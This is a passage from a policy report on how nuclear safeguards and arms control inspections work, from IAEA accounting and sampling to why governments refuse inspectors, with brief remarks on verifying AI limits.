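Conversion time is only the last part of the breakout time, which runs from a decision to break a rule to possession of the forbidden capability. The IAEA's estimates of conversion time assume that the state has already built the necessary plants, practised with substitute materials, and assembled and tested every other component of the bomb. Few states would be that well prepared, so the warning time would usually be longer. But for metal, the one-month goal is too long even by these estimates. A fully prepared state that removed plutonium metal the day after an inspection could finish the parts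 before the next one. Inspectors would still discover the theft, and that prospect might deter the state, but other governments would have little time to prevent the bomb.

### Material accounting

To locate losses, a plant's operator divides the plant into "material balance areas" and measures whatever enters or leaves each one. The IAEA calculates the material unaccounted for (MUF) as the opening stock plus additions, minus removals, minus the closing stock. Suppose an area starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 290 kg. It should then hold 510 kg. If the stocktaking finds 506 kg, the MUF is 4 kg.

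Even a plant that has diverted nothing will almost never have a material unaccounted for (MUF) figure of exactly zero, because instruments are imprecise and some material sticks to pipes and filters. Inspectors therefore check whether the difference is larger than these errors can explain. If the combined error has a standard deviation of 2 kg, such a plant would show a discrepancy of at least 4 kg, in either direction, about 5% of the time. If the standard deviation is 4 kg, it would show one that large about a third of the time.

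Accounting works less well as plants get bigger, because the measurement error grows with the amount of material processed. Suppose inspectors raise an alarm when the material unaccounted for (MUF) exceeds three standard deviations, and someone removes 8 kg. If the standard deviation is 2 kg, the inspectors have about an 84% chance of noticing. At a plant that processes 800 kg a year with an overall error of 1%, the standard deviation is 8 kg and the chance drops to about 2%. Inspectors could lower the threshold, but they would then suspect more honest operators. The IAEA usually keeps the chance of a false alarm low, for example at 1%.

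Better instruments and more frequent stocktaking make missing material easier to detect. In some plants the operator keeps an almost continuous account of each item and shares it with the IAEA, which can draw up material balances during the year. Inspectors also track material unaccounted for (MUF) over several periods, because honest errors should partly cancel out while repeated small thefts add up.

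These calculations use the operator's figures, which may be false, so inspectors have to weigh containers, measure their radiation and send samples to a laboratory to check whether the contents match the records.

### Seals, cameras and visits

Inspectors cannot remeasure everything at each visit, so they use seals and cameras to preserve what the IAEA calls "continuity of knowledge". If inspectors have measured a container and its seal is intact, they can usually assume that the contents have not changed. Each seal has unique markings that make it hard to replace unnoticed. Some contain a fibre-optic loop and a battery-powered circuit that records every opening. Cameras and radiation detectors monitor the movement of fuel between visits and, where the government agrees, send encrypted data directly to the IAEA.

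Workers sometimes break a seal by accident or in an emergency, so a broken seal does not prove theft. Inspectors measure the material again to check whether any is missing. A long gap in inspections is harder to make up for, as in Iran, where the IAEA stopped verification activities after Israel and the United States attacked nuclear sites in June 2025 (IAEA, 2026).

Governments have limited inspections in several ways. On routine visits, inspectors can access only agreed "strategic points" and the relevant records. They normally give at least 24 hours' notice for plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere. The government can also reject a particular inspector.

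The standard agreement limits the time inspectors may spend at each facility per year. The limit is 50 person-days for a reactor or sealed store. For a plant with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, it is 30 person-days times the square root of the plant's stock, yearly throughput or potential output, whichever is largest. These amounts are in kilograms, with uranium weighted by its enrichment. The limit for such a plant is never below 450 person-days. A plant with 900 kg of plutonium could thus receive up to 900 person-days of inspection, equivalent to three inspectors working full-time. A plant four times as large could receive only twice as much.

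Inspectors can make better use of limited time by making some routine visits without notice. Suppose a violation leaves visible evidence for ten days and inspectors come on one random day in each 30-day month. They would have about a one-in-three chance of arriving while the evidence was there, and about a 70% chance of catching at least one of three such violations in different months. If the operator knew the dates in advance, it could time every violation so that no evidence was visible during a visit.

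At some fuel factories, the operator sends its daily figures to a secure electronic mailbox before it knows whether inspectors are coming, so it cannot adjust them to suit the visit. Inspectors also visit several plants at about the same time, so that nobody can move material from one plant to another to have it counted twice.

### How many items to check

Inspectors who face a store of 1,000 containers usually measure a random sample. The IAEA calculates the size of the sample with the formula

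n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

where N is the number of items in the store, d is the number that someone has falsified, and b is the chance of missing all of them that the inspectors will accept. They round n up to a whole number.

If inspectors check n of the N items, the chance that they miss any one falsified item is 1 − n/N. The chance that they miss all d falsified items is approximately (1 − n/N)^d. Setting that equal to b and solving for n gives the formula.

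Inspectors do not know how many containers a state may have emptied, but they can work out the fewest it would need to empty to get a given amount of material. A state that wanted 8 kg of plutonium from containers holding 0.8 kg each would have to empty at least ten. If there are 1,000 containers, inspectors need to check 206 to have a 90% chance of selecting at least one of those ten. If a single container held the whole 8 kg, the state would need to empty only one, and inspectors would have to check 900 for the same chance of selecting it.

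The IAEA commonly plans for a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of detection. For a store of 1,000 items, the required samples are:

| Chance of selecting a falsified item | 1 falsified | 10 falsified | 100 falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 23 | 3 |
| 50% | 500 | 67 | 7 |
| 90% | 900 | 206 | 23 |

A small sample is enough to find widespread cheating, but not to find one missing item. Seals are especially useful for large containers, because inspectors do not need to remeasure a container whose seal is intact.

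These figures assume that inspectors always recognise a falsified item once they have selected it. An empty container is easy to recognise, but one that has lost a tenth of its contents might pass a quick test. If the instrument identifies a particular falsified item only 80% of the time, a 90% chance of selecting that item becomes a 72% chance of detecting it. The IAEA therefore combines quick tests on many items with precise measurements on a few.

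A much more serious limitation is that N includes only the items the state has declared. If a state makes bomb material at a hidden plant from uranium it never reported, d is zero at the declared sites. Inspectors could measure all 1,000 containers perfectly and still have no chance of finding the violation.

Hidden sites make a clean inspection much less reassuring. Suppose again that a rival starts with a 20% suspicion of cheating, and that inspectors would catch 90% of cheating that involved declared material. If all cheats used declared material, a clean inspection would lower the rival's suspicion to about 2%. If half of them used hidden sites instead, it would fall only to about 12%. Stricter inspection of declared material also gives a determined cheat more reason to choose a hidden site.

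### Iraq's hidden programme

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its comprehensive safeguards agreement came into force in 1972. During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. They correctly found that no declared fuel was missing. But Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors had no right to enter on routine visits. One method relied on calutrons, bulky electromagnetic machines that the United States had used during the Second World War and that most specialists considered obsolete.

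The IAEA discovered this only after Iraq had lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the UN Security Council made Iraq accept inspections anywhere in the country as a condition of the ceasefire. That June, acting on intelligence from the United States, inspectors tried to stop a convoy of trucks carrying equipment. Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots, but the inspectors photographed parts of calutrons. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme in July, and in September inspectors found documents showing that it had also been designing a weapon.

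Iraq also planned to make a bomb from material it had declared. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it secretly began preparing to extract highly enriched uranium from its reactor fuel and build the weapon before inspectors noticed. An inspection that November found all the fuel in place, and the Gulf War interrupted the work. The IAEA did not learn of the plan until 1995. Inspections every six months would have been too infrequent to give much warning.

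Inspections failed largely because their scope was too narrow. The comprehensive agreement required Iraq to put all its nuclear material under safeguards, but the IAEA had concentrated on checking whether Iraq's declaration was correct and had done little to check whether it was complete. According to Bytchkov and Carlson (2024), the most significant changes in the safeguards system came after 1991.

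### What the Additional Protocol added

If the IAEA considered a government's information inadequate, it could already request a "special inspection" at additional places. But it had to consult the government and get its agreement to the wider access, and North Korea refused such a request in 1993.

That year the IAEA began Programme 93+2, a review of ways to check whether countries' declarations were complete. The agency could introduce some of the proposals under existing agreements, but others needed new legal authority. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, a model text that grants this authority in countries that choose to adopt it.

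A country that accepts the International Atomic Energy Agency's Additional Protocol must report not only its nuclear material but also its uranium mines, its research related to making nuclear fuel, and its manufacture and export of certain nuclear equipment. It must also describe every building on its nuclear sites, which would have covered the buildings that inspectors could not enter at Tuwaitha in Iraq. A hidden enrichment plant needs uranium, machinery and trained people, so a government hiding one would have to keep more of its public activities consistent with its false reports. Inspectors can compare those reports with trade records, scientific papers, satellite pictures and information from other governments.

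The Protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access" to a wider range of places. They can visit selected locations to check for undeclared material or to follow up on an inconsistency in a country's declaration. They usually give 24 hours' notice, but two hours is enough for another building on a site they are already inspecting. The IAEA may not use this right "mechanistically or systematically" to check everything a country reports.

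A government can request managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. It might hide commercially valuable equipment, for example, but the limits must still let inspectors answer the question they came to investigate. If the government cannot provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means, such as a visit to a neighbouring location. These rules protect legitimate secrets, but inspectors and the government can still disagree about how much it could have shown.

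#### Environmental samples

Inspectors gained a powerful technical method in the same period. They wipe equipment and walls with very clean cotton cloths, then send the cloths to laboratories that can analyse individual particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. The proportions of isotopes in a particle can show, for example, that a plant has enriched uranium further than it declared. It is difficult to remove every particle from a building. In 1992, samples from North Korea suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted.

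The method is so sensitive that a particle from an inspector's sleeve could lead to a false accusation. Inspectors therefore work in pairs, with one handling the cloth and the other assisting. Before they enter, they also take samples from their own hands and clothing so that the laboratory can recognise anything they brought with them.

A sample can show what someone handled at a site, but inspectors first need to know which site to visit. Syria, which had a comprehensive agreement but no Additional Protocol, built what the IAEA later judged was very likely an undeclared reactor. Israel bombed it in 2007. Syria had cleared the site by the time inspectors visited in 2008, but they still found particles of processed uranium. Syria then refused further visits to the site, and inspectors could not determine from the particles alone what it had been doing there.

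The Protocol also provides for sampling air, water and soil over a large area, which might help to locate a hidden plant. The IAEA cannot ask for access to take these samples until its board has approved the method and the procedures.

#### How many countries have accepted it

By the IAEA's count, 144 countries had an Additional Protocol in force on 30 June 2025, and 138 of them also had comprehensive safeguards agreements. A year later, the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna put the number with both at 140, after Somalia and Guinea had joined. In 2024, 45 countries had a comprehensive agreement without an Additional Protocol in force. Most of them have little or no nuclear industry, but they include Iran, which signed the Protocol in 2003 and never ratified it.

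### Reaching a conclusion

The IAEA evaluates each country by combining the government's reports, its own measurements and information from other sources. Analysts map the "acquisition paths" by which the country could obtain material for a bomb. One path might begin with declared spent fuel, continue with secret reprocessing at a declared plant and end at a hidden workshop that turns the plutonium into metal. Detecting any one step can be enough to expose the effort. If inspectors had an independent 50% chance of detecting each of the three steps, they would have an 87.5% chance of detecting at least one. In practice the chances are not fully independent, because a government that hides one step well probably hides the others well too.

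Most problems inspectors find have innocent causes, such as copying errors. The IAEA calls an inconsistency in the records a "discrepancy" and asks the government or operator to explain it. A large unexplained difference in the stocks, a refusal of access or signs of tampering may count as an "anomaly", which could prevent the IAEA from reaching a conclusion about the country.

For countries with only a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA's usual favourable conclusion is that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. Where the Protocol is also in force, the IAEA can reach the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material did. To do so, it must have found no sign of diversion, of undeclared production at declared plants or of undeclared material anywhere in the country. In 2024 it reached this conclusion for 75 of the 137 countries that had both instruments. In 2026 the European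 Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, again counted 75, with evaluations continuing for another 63. The Protocol gives the IAEA more to examine, and the examination can take years.

Even the broader conclusion is inferred from the absence of warning signs, so its strength depends on how likely those signs would be to appear if a hidden programme existed. The IAEA says it aims to provide "credible assurances" and acknowledges that absolute assurance is impossible.

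The IAEA also uses the broader conclusion to decide where to focus its inspections. Its older Safeguards Criteria prescribed the same checks for similar plants everywhere. Since the early 2000s it has increasingly designed a separate approach for each country. Where it has reached the broader conclusion, it can inspect some plants less often, which frees inspectors for harder cases. Russia and some other governments objected that tailoring inspections could let political preferences influence technical decisions. The IAEA replied by listing six factors it may consider, including a country's nuclear capabilities and how well it cooperates with inspectors.

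### Definitions and worst-case thinking

Ankit Panda and James McKeon, two specialists in nuclear weapons policy, have drawn lessons from nuclear verification for verifying limits on AI. Panda's *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026) distinguishes the IAEA's work from arms control. The IAEA checks that a civilian nuclear programme inside a country is really civilian, while in arms control states check each other's compliance with limits they have negotiated. Writers on AI often move between the two without noticing. Panda considers politics a greater obstacle than technology in both.

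Definitions and mechanics are tedious but critical to inspections, as the IAEA's glossary shows. It defines a person-day of inspection as one inspector having access to a plant for up to eight hours, because governments have agreed to a fixed number of such days. The choice of where safeguards begin matters more. The full procedures apply only to uranium pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment, not to ore. A country that secretly bought or mined ore could therefore have a stock that never entered the accounts, which is one reason the Additional Protocol requires information about mines.

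Another gap is that a comprehensive safeguards agreement prohibits nuclear explosives but not every military use, so a country can withdraw material from safeguards to fuel a submarine. The country must tell the IAEA and make an arrangement with it for the period when inspectors cannot apply the usual checks, and it must not use the material for explosives during that time. The drafters left the details of these arrangements open, which became a practical problem decades later when Australia and Brazil, neither of which has nuclear weapons, decided to acquire nuclear-powered submarines.

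Panda's other lesson is that good verification helps governments avoid worst-case thinking. The more harm a technology could do, the harder it is for governments to dismiss the worst possibilities, and uncertainty about a rival's capabilities can push them into costly responses. For example, American planners never entirely stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. Reliable information about what a rival has can make such fears easier to control.

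When the IAEA estimates conversion times, it assumes the worst case, in which the state has prepared everything except the nuclear material. This assumption adds relatively little work, because its main effect is to make inspections more frequent. Demanding certainty that no violation existed would add far more. If one item in 1,000 were falsified, inspectors would have to check 990 items instead of 900 to raise their chance of selecting it from 90% to 99%, and the extra checks would not help them find a hidden plant.

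## Why governments keep inspectors out

Governments that intend to keep a rule often refuse to give inspectors full access, even though it could reassure their rivals and let both sides spend less on weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this to the transparency-security trade-off, in which access good enough to prove compliance may also reveal military weaknesses. Inspectors who search a base for forbidden missiles may learn how to attack it and how good its permitted weapons are.

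Fear of cheating, the more obvious explanation, is incomplete because a state can dispel its rival's fear by allowing inspections. Coe and Vaynman built a mathematical model of when a state would be willing to allow them.

### A model of arming and inspection

In the model, one state might arm and another watches it. In each period they are dividing something worth 1, such as territory or influence, and the watching state either attacks or offers a division. "Attack" stands for any costly response, including sanctions, air strikes or its own arms build-up. The arming state decides whether to allow monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. If it accepts, it can secretly invest in arms.

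Investing costs k and succeeds within the period with probability l. Success becomes known at once, because a newly armed state wants its rival to know. If the attempt fails, the watching state detects the attempt with probability t. When the arming state is closed, t depends on the watching state's own intelligence. Letting inspectors in can raise t. Both states value each period at a fraction D of the one before, so all the periods together are worth 1/(1 − D) times the present one.

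Without a deal, the arming state invests, and the watching state may attack first to prevent it. Both waste resources they could have shared. Under a deal, the arming state stays unarmed and receives a more generous division. If the watching state catches it investing, the deal ends. S is the value that the deal saves compared with that outcome, and G is what the arming state gains by succeeding rather than being punished. A deal without inspectors is possible if

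D[l + t(1 − l)]S ≥ −k + D × l × G

The right side is the temptation to cheat, which is the discounted chance of success times the gain, minus the cost. The left side is what the cheating state stands to lose. The watching state can offer a reward of at most S, because with any larger reward it would do better without a deal. The cheating state loses the reward either if it succeeds, because its arms become known, or if it fails and gets caught.

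For example, if D = 0.95, l = 0.1, k = 0.2, S = 4 and G = 12, the temptation is 0.94. At t = 0.10, the expected loss is only 0.72, so the arming state would cheat and the deal would fail. The deal holds once t reaches about 0.16, even though detection is far from certain, because a state that cheats risks losing a valuable arrangement. But if l, the chance of success, doubles to 0.2, t has to be about 0.43. A state with experienced weapons scientists therefore needs much closer watching than one without them.

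#### How access can destroy the deal

If the watching state's intelligence is not good enough, inspectors can raise t. The same condition must then hold at the higher t, and the deal must also satisfy a second one:

1 + D × W − k + D[l × N + (1 − l)C] ≤ 1/(1 − D)

Either state can abandon an inspection deal. The watching state can use what the inspectors learned to attack while the other is still open to inspection, which would get it W. The arming state can expel the inspectors and try to arm, which is worth N to it if it succeeds and C if it fails. The deal has to be worth at least as much to each state as abandoning it. If those two amounts, together with the value of the present period, add up to more than the total available, no division can satisfy both.

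In the illustration, the total is 20. A conflict without inspectors would leave the watching state with 11 and the arming state with 5, and would destroy the remaining 4. Successful arming would raise the arming state's value to 17. These figures match the S and G above, and with them the second condition holds only if W is no more than about 14. The table assumes that the arming state loses whatever inspection adds to the watching state's value from an attack.

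| Arrangement | t | W | Does it deter cheating? | Can both sides afford to keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inspectors | 0.10 | 11 | No (0.72 is less than 0.94) | Does not arise |
| Inspectors at a few sites | 0.30 | 12 | Yes (1.41 exceeds 1.04) | Yes (18.1 is less than 20) |
| Inspectors anywhere, at any time | 0.90 | 15 | Yes (3.46 exceeds 1.32) | No (20.9 exceeds 20) |
| Inspectors at a few sites that hold other secrets | 0.30 | 15 | Yes (1.41 exceeds 1.32) | No (20.9 exceeds 20) |

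Unlimited access is excellent at catching cheating, but it makes an attack so attractive to the rival that the arming state could not trust the rival to keep the deal. In the last row, even modest access has this effect, because inspecting the sites reveals too much other information.

The trade-off between checking compliance and protecting military secrets is more severe for some rules than for others. Plants that make material for nuclear bombs are large, few and slow, so inspectors can watch them without seeing much else. Turning the material into a weapon takes little space and resembles ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors would need access to many military bases. The trade-off is less severe in countries where a free press already reports on military affairs and private firms own the relevant sites, because inspectors reveal less that is new.

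In the model, if inspection revealed nothing militarily useful, some level of imperfect access would always make a deal possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. Without a deal, a state stays closed even when its rival already knows it is arming. Coe and Vaynman explain in the appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the state does this to protect its position in a conflict. Refusing inspectors is therefore weaker evidence of a hidden programme than it looks.

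The model also assumes that monitoring costs nothing and never raises a false alarm, although real inspectors often find innocent discrepancies. It further assumes that each side knows how much damage inspection would do to the other, which was not true in Iraq.

### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. A new UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, carried out inspections alongside the IAEA. Iraq had to prove that it had complied, according to the Arms Control Association, and the Council linked the lifting of sanctions to disarmament. Iraq concealed parts of its programmes for years, and inspectors learned of them only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. But it kept obstructing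 inspectors, who left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes.

Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam obstructed weapons inspectors mainly to protect himself. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Iraq's Special Security Office was responsible both for hiding the weapons programmes and for guarding Saddam, so inspectors who questioned its staff about weapons could also learn how to reach him. His palaces were big enough to conceal a weapons programme, but he also lived in them. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites like these. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether accepting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

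Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as a sign that it still had weapons, although some intelligence analysts pointed out that Iraq might have another motive. By 2002 the American judgement that Iraq had active weapons programmes rested almost entirely on presumption. Iraq had previously hidden things well, so the lack of direct evidence did not reassure anyone.

In principle, a neutral inspectorate could avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state is complying and keeping everything else secret. UNSCOM was supposed to be neutral, but the CIA penetrated it, which shows why a government might not trust inspectors to keep its secrets.

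Coe and Vaynman go further and claim that without the trade-off, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. This claim is too strong. Iraqi leaders had come to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions, so they saw little to gain from cooperating. When inspectors returned in November 2002, they visited presidential sites and found no sign of a revived nuclear programme, but the United States invaded four months later. The trade-off explains well which sites Iraq kept closed in the 1990s, but it explains less well why the United States went to war after Iraq had opened them.

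### Between the world wars

In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. The Washington treaty of 1922 and the London treaty of 1930 restricted the size and guns of warships but did not provide for inspectors. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and journalists could see them. Britain's Admiralty thought inspecting their numbers and guns was "clearly unnecessary". Spies might miss a small excess in tonnage, but such an excess would not have changed the balance of power.

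Armies and air forces were harder to watch. A country with conscription could turn civilians into soldiers quickly, and aircraft factories could switch from airliners to bombers. Limits on either force would have needed inspectors. The victors of the First World War had already inspected Germany under the Treaty of Versailles, and Britain and France believed the inspections had worked. France therefore wanted inspections in any wider agreement.

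Britain refused inspection to hide its military weakness from a friend as well as from possible enemies. Its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and the Admiralty wrote in 1932 that this was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. Britain had also promised to defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared French inspectors would discover that Britain could do little to keep that promise. American officials similarly worried about what Japan might learn about their defences in the Philippines.

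Coe and Vaynman examined conference transcripts and internal British and American papers and found little support for another possible explanation, that governments limited the weapons they considered offensive. Each government tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive, and the negotiators never agreed on a definition of offensive weapons.

### The superpowers

American and Soviet officials recognised from the start of the Cold War that inspections could expose their own secrets. In 1951 the CIA studied what each side would learn from a mutual inspection of armed forces. It concluded that frequent and unrestricted inspection would make Soviet concealment harder but would also expose more American secrets. The United States would gain more general information, because the Soviet Union was so closed, but Soviet inspectors would "gain heavily" in atomic research. In 1959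 the Soviet Union said in a disarmament proposal to the United Nations that information from inspections might harm a country's security until disarmament was complete.

For most of the Cold War, the United States demanded inspections and the Soviet Union rejected them. American officials sometimes proposed access that they would have found unacceptable at home, confident that Moscow would refuse and take the blame. They became more cautious when refusal was no longer certain. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. As agreement came closer, officials realised that Soviet inspectors could enter American plants working on stealth aircraft and radar, and the CIA recommended dropping inspections altogether. Critics called the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a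 breakfast-cereal factory. The two sides settled on much narrower access in their 1987 treaty.

In 1984, the US Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted chemical weapons inspectors to have unimpeded access to all government facilities. The intelligence agencies, the State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected to proposing access that the United States could not accept itself.

Agreements without inspectors became possible once outside observation was good enough. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of long-range missiles and bombers, with extensive inspections, and the Soviet Union refused. In 1972 the two countries limited missile launchers in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement (SALT I) and relied on satellites to check compliance. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites, which could detect the launchers but not the missiles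 inside them. They acknowledge that Moscow also refused in 1964 because it was behind and a freeze would have kept it behind.

The arms races in these three cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off arose in the most expensive rivalries, and in democracies as well as dictatorships. The 40% figure does not measure how much spending the trade-off caused, because other obstacles were present in each case and some of the spending would have continued under any likely treaty.

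### Three inspections or seven

The main dispute in the talks on banning nuclear tests was over a few inspections a year. Instruments outside a country could detect most underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to some of the suspicious sites. In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, compared with the 20 the United States suggested, according to Time's *world test ban chronology*. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew the offer and said that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

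On 19 December 1962, after the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, renewed the offer, writing to President Kennedy that he would accept two or three inspections a year. He believed that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had already offered between two and four. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the two conversations in question had been informal and without an interpreter.

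Kennedy tried to separate inspection from spying. In his reply, *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), he offered to accept any reasonable precaution against espionage while inspectors travelled to a site, provided they could confirm where they were and examine the area freely. He also admitted that he did not fully understand why inspections gave Khrushchev such difficulty.

In July 1962 the American ambassador in Moscow, Llewellyn Thompson, suggested why Khrushchev opposed inspection. He reported that Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles, but thought it "probably more important" that Khrushchev wanted to hide his relative weakness, according to a State Department *Editorial Note*. The Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States, and a rival that knew where they all were might be able to destroy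 them in a first strike. Khrushchev had much the same motive as the British ministers of the 1930s.

In February 1963 the United States reduced its demand to seven inspections a year, while Khrushchev stayed at two or three. Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not as seismologists' findings. But the difference also mattered technically. William Foster, the head of the US disarmament agency, expected 40 or 50 unidentified seismic events a year in the Soviet Union and thought intelligence might explain up to half of them, according to the CIA director's notes in the State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963).

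Suppose 24 suspicious events remained, and inspectors chose among them at random and always recognised a test. If only one event was a test, inspectors would have a 12.5% chance of finding it with three visits and 29% with seven. If six were tests, the chance of finding at least one would be about 60% with three visits and 91% with seven. The six-test case matters more, because a country would usually need several tests to develop a weapon. American scientists expected to need six or eight for one new design. Foster's staff believed that the Soviet Union could get away with one small test or perhaps a few, but not a meaningful series.

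Three visits would thus have provided a substantial deterrent, though a weaker one than seven. Foster was willing to accept six, so further bargaining might have closed the gap. But on 15 July 1963 Khrushchev told the American and British negotiators that he would permit no inspections, as another State Department *Editorial Note* records. Within weeks the three governments had signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where they could detect violations from outside. Underground testing remained legal and continued for decades.

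### Dual-use technology

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others, and dual use is a large part of the reason. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out that almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so the label "dual-use" is little help in judging whether governments can control a technology. They examine two narrower properties.

"Distinguishability" is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, but a uranium enrichment plant can look the same for either use. When the two uses look alike, inspectors have to get closer. "Integration" is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Nuclear weapons and reactors have few uses and usually stand apart from other equipment, so inspecting them reveals little about the rest of a country's forces.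 Drones have many uses, and inspectors at a drone factory might learn about several other weapons and products. In the model, low distinguishability means a state must grant more access to reach a given t, and high integration means each bit of access adds more to W.

Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies and split some of them by period, which gave 29 cases.

| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
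|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Best prospects (2 cases): early satellites, long-range rockets from 1970 | Intrusive inspection needed but often acceptable (6 cases): nuclear and chemical technology, early rockets |
| Many uses | Monitoring from outside or restricted inspection (16 cases): warships, aircraft, artillery | "Dead zone" (5 cases): cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, space systems after 1970 |

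Space technology moved from the best group to the worst. Early satellites did only a few jobs, and American intelligence could usually tell what Soviet ones were for. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, therefore needed no inspectors for satellites. In the 1970s, after the Apollo Moon missions, crewed spaceflight shifted towards space stations, which could take part in many kinds of rendezvous in orbit. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. Armies, shipping companies and surveyors also came to rely on satellites.

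When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviet side wanted the ban to include the American Space Shuttle. The United States considered the Shuttle civilian but had trouble proving it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, because systems built for other purposes could also attack satellites. It added that information disclosed by inspections could create "an unacceptable risk". All three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

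Nuclear technology shows that governments will accept close inspection when it reveals little beyond whether they are complying. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage. But they did not mention any danger to their armed forces, and they saw an advantage in letting the Soviets confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

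The evidence has some weaknesses, since Vaynman and Volpe classified the cases themselves and more than half fall into one group. The only treaty in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, fits their account because it lacks verification. In explaining the missile talks, Vaynman and Volpe stress that missiles had become easier to recognise, whereas Coe and Vaynman stress that American satellites had improved. The satellites had already found the main Soviet launch sites by 1962, but the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch pads for missiles and spacecraft. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in underground silos and space rockets had become larger and visibly different. The satellites improved in the same years, so the success of SALT I cannot show which change mattered more. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone as well.

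### Other explanations

#### Domestic opposition

Many historians of arms control blame domestic politics more than espionage. Kennedy had reason to mention the "concern of our Congress" to Khrushchev. A State Department list of documents includes a July 1962 letter in which Representative Chet Holifield and Senator Henry Jackson told him they were concerned about the American negotiating position. The department's February 1963 list includes a memorandum on the Joint Chiefs' concerns.

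Coe and Vaynman reply that such disputes are mostly about how likely cheating is and how much it would matter. If inspections carried no military risk, a government could adopt the level of access that its most suspicious critics demanded. This argument holds for critics who object to weak verification, but some object to the limit itself. The Joint Chiefs had argued since 1961 that stopping tests delayed the development of American weapons, and more visits to Soviet earthquake zones would not have prevented that delay.

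Officials may also want secrecy to protect themselves. In 1986 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the Soviet General Staff, warned the Politburo that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were. Civilian leaders overruled him because they had concluded that inspection would embarrass the generals without changing the balance of power much. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, later wrote that opposition to inspections had basically been an attempt to hide "our weaknesses and inadequacies". The Soviet Union had therefore refused access for years partly because the people who judged the risk had a personal interest in exaggerating it.

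#### Hope of a decisive lead

A state that expects to win an arms race may not want a deal, however much access inspectors would have. Daley argues that if a large lead in AI would bring a lasting advantage, the leader gains nothing by warning its rival. The model always allows a deal when inspection reveals no military secrets, but this result depends on the assumption that only a little arming can happen before the watching state reacts. If l is 0.5 in the earlier illustration, the temptation to cheat is 5.5, while the most a cheat could lose is 3.8, even if detection is certain. The deal then fails even if inspection reveals no secrets. Hope of a decisive lead is therefore a separate obstacle, and it matters most for technologies with a short breakout time.

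#### Commercial secrecy

Governments also worry about trade secrets, especially when a military technology is closely related to many civilian ones. Chemical weapons have a narrow military role, but the chemical industry supplies much of the economy. Vaynman and Volpe found that companies pressed for limits on inspection to protect their secrets during negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The companies got limits, but the treaty still provides for inspectors. So far, commercial secrecy has affected the form of inspection more than whether governments accept it. It could matter more where a company's secrets are also a source of national power.

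#### Limits on searches

Some governments cannot promise foreign inspectors immediate entry to private property because their constitutions restrict searches. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, and in 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that safety inspectors generally need a warrant to enter a business without the owner's consent. They can get one without evidence of a particular violation, for example under a neutral inspection plan. The warrant requirement therefore mostly delays inspections, though a delay can matter if a violator could remove the evidence in a few hours. Legal protections for private property do not explain why governments close their own military bases to inspectors or why the Soviet Union refused inspections.

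#### Unequal rules

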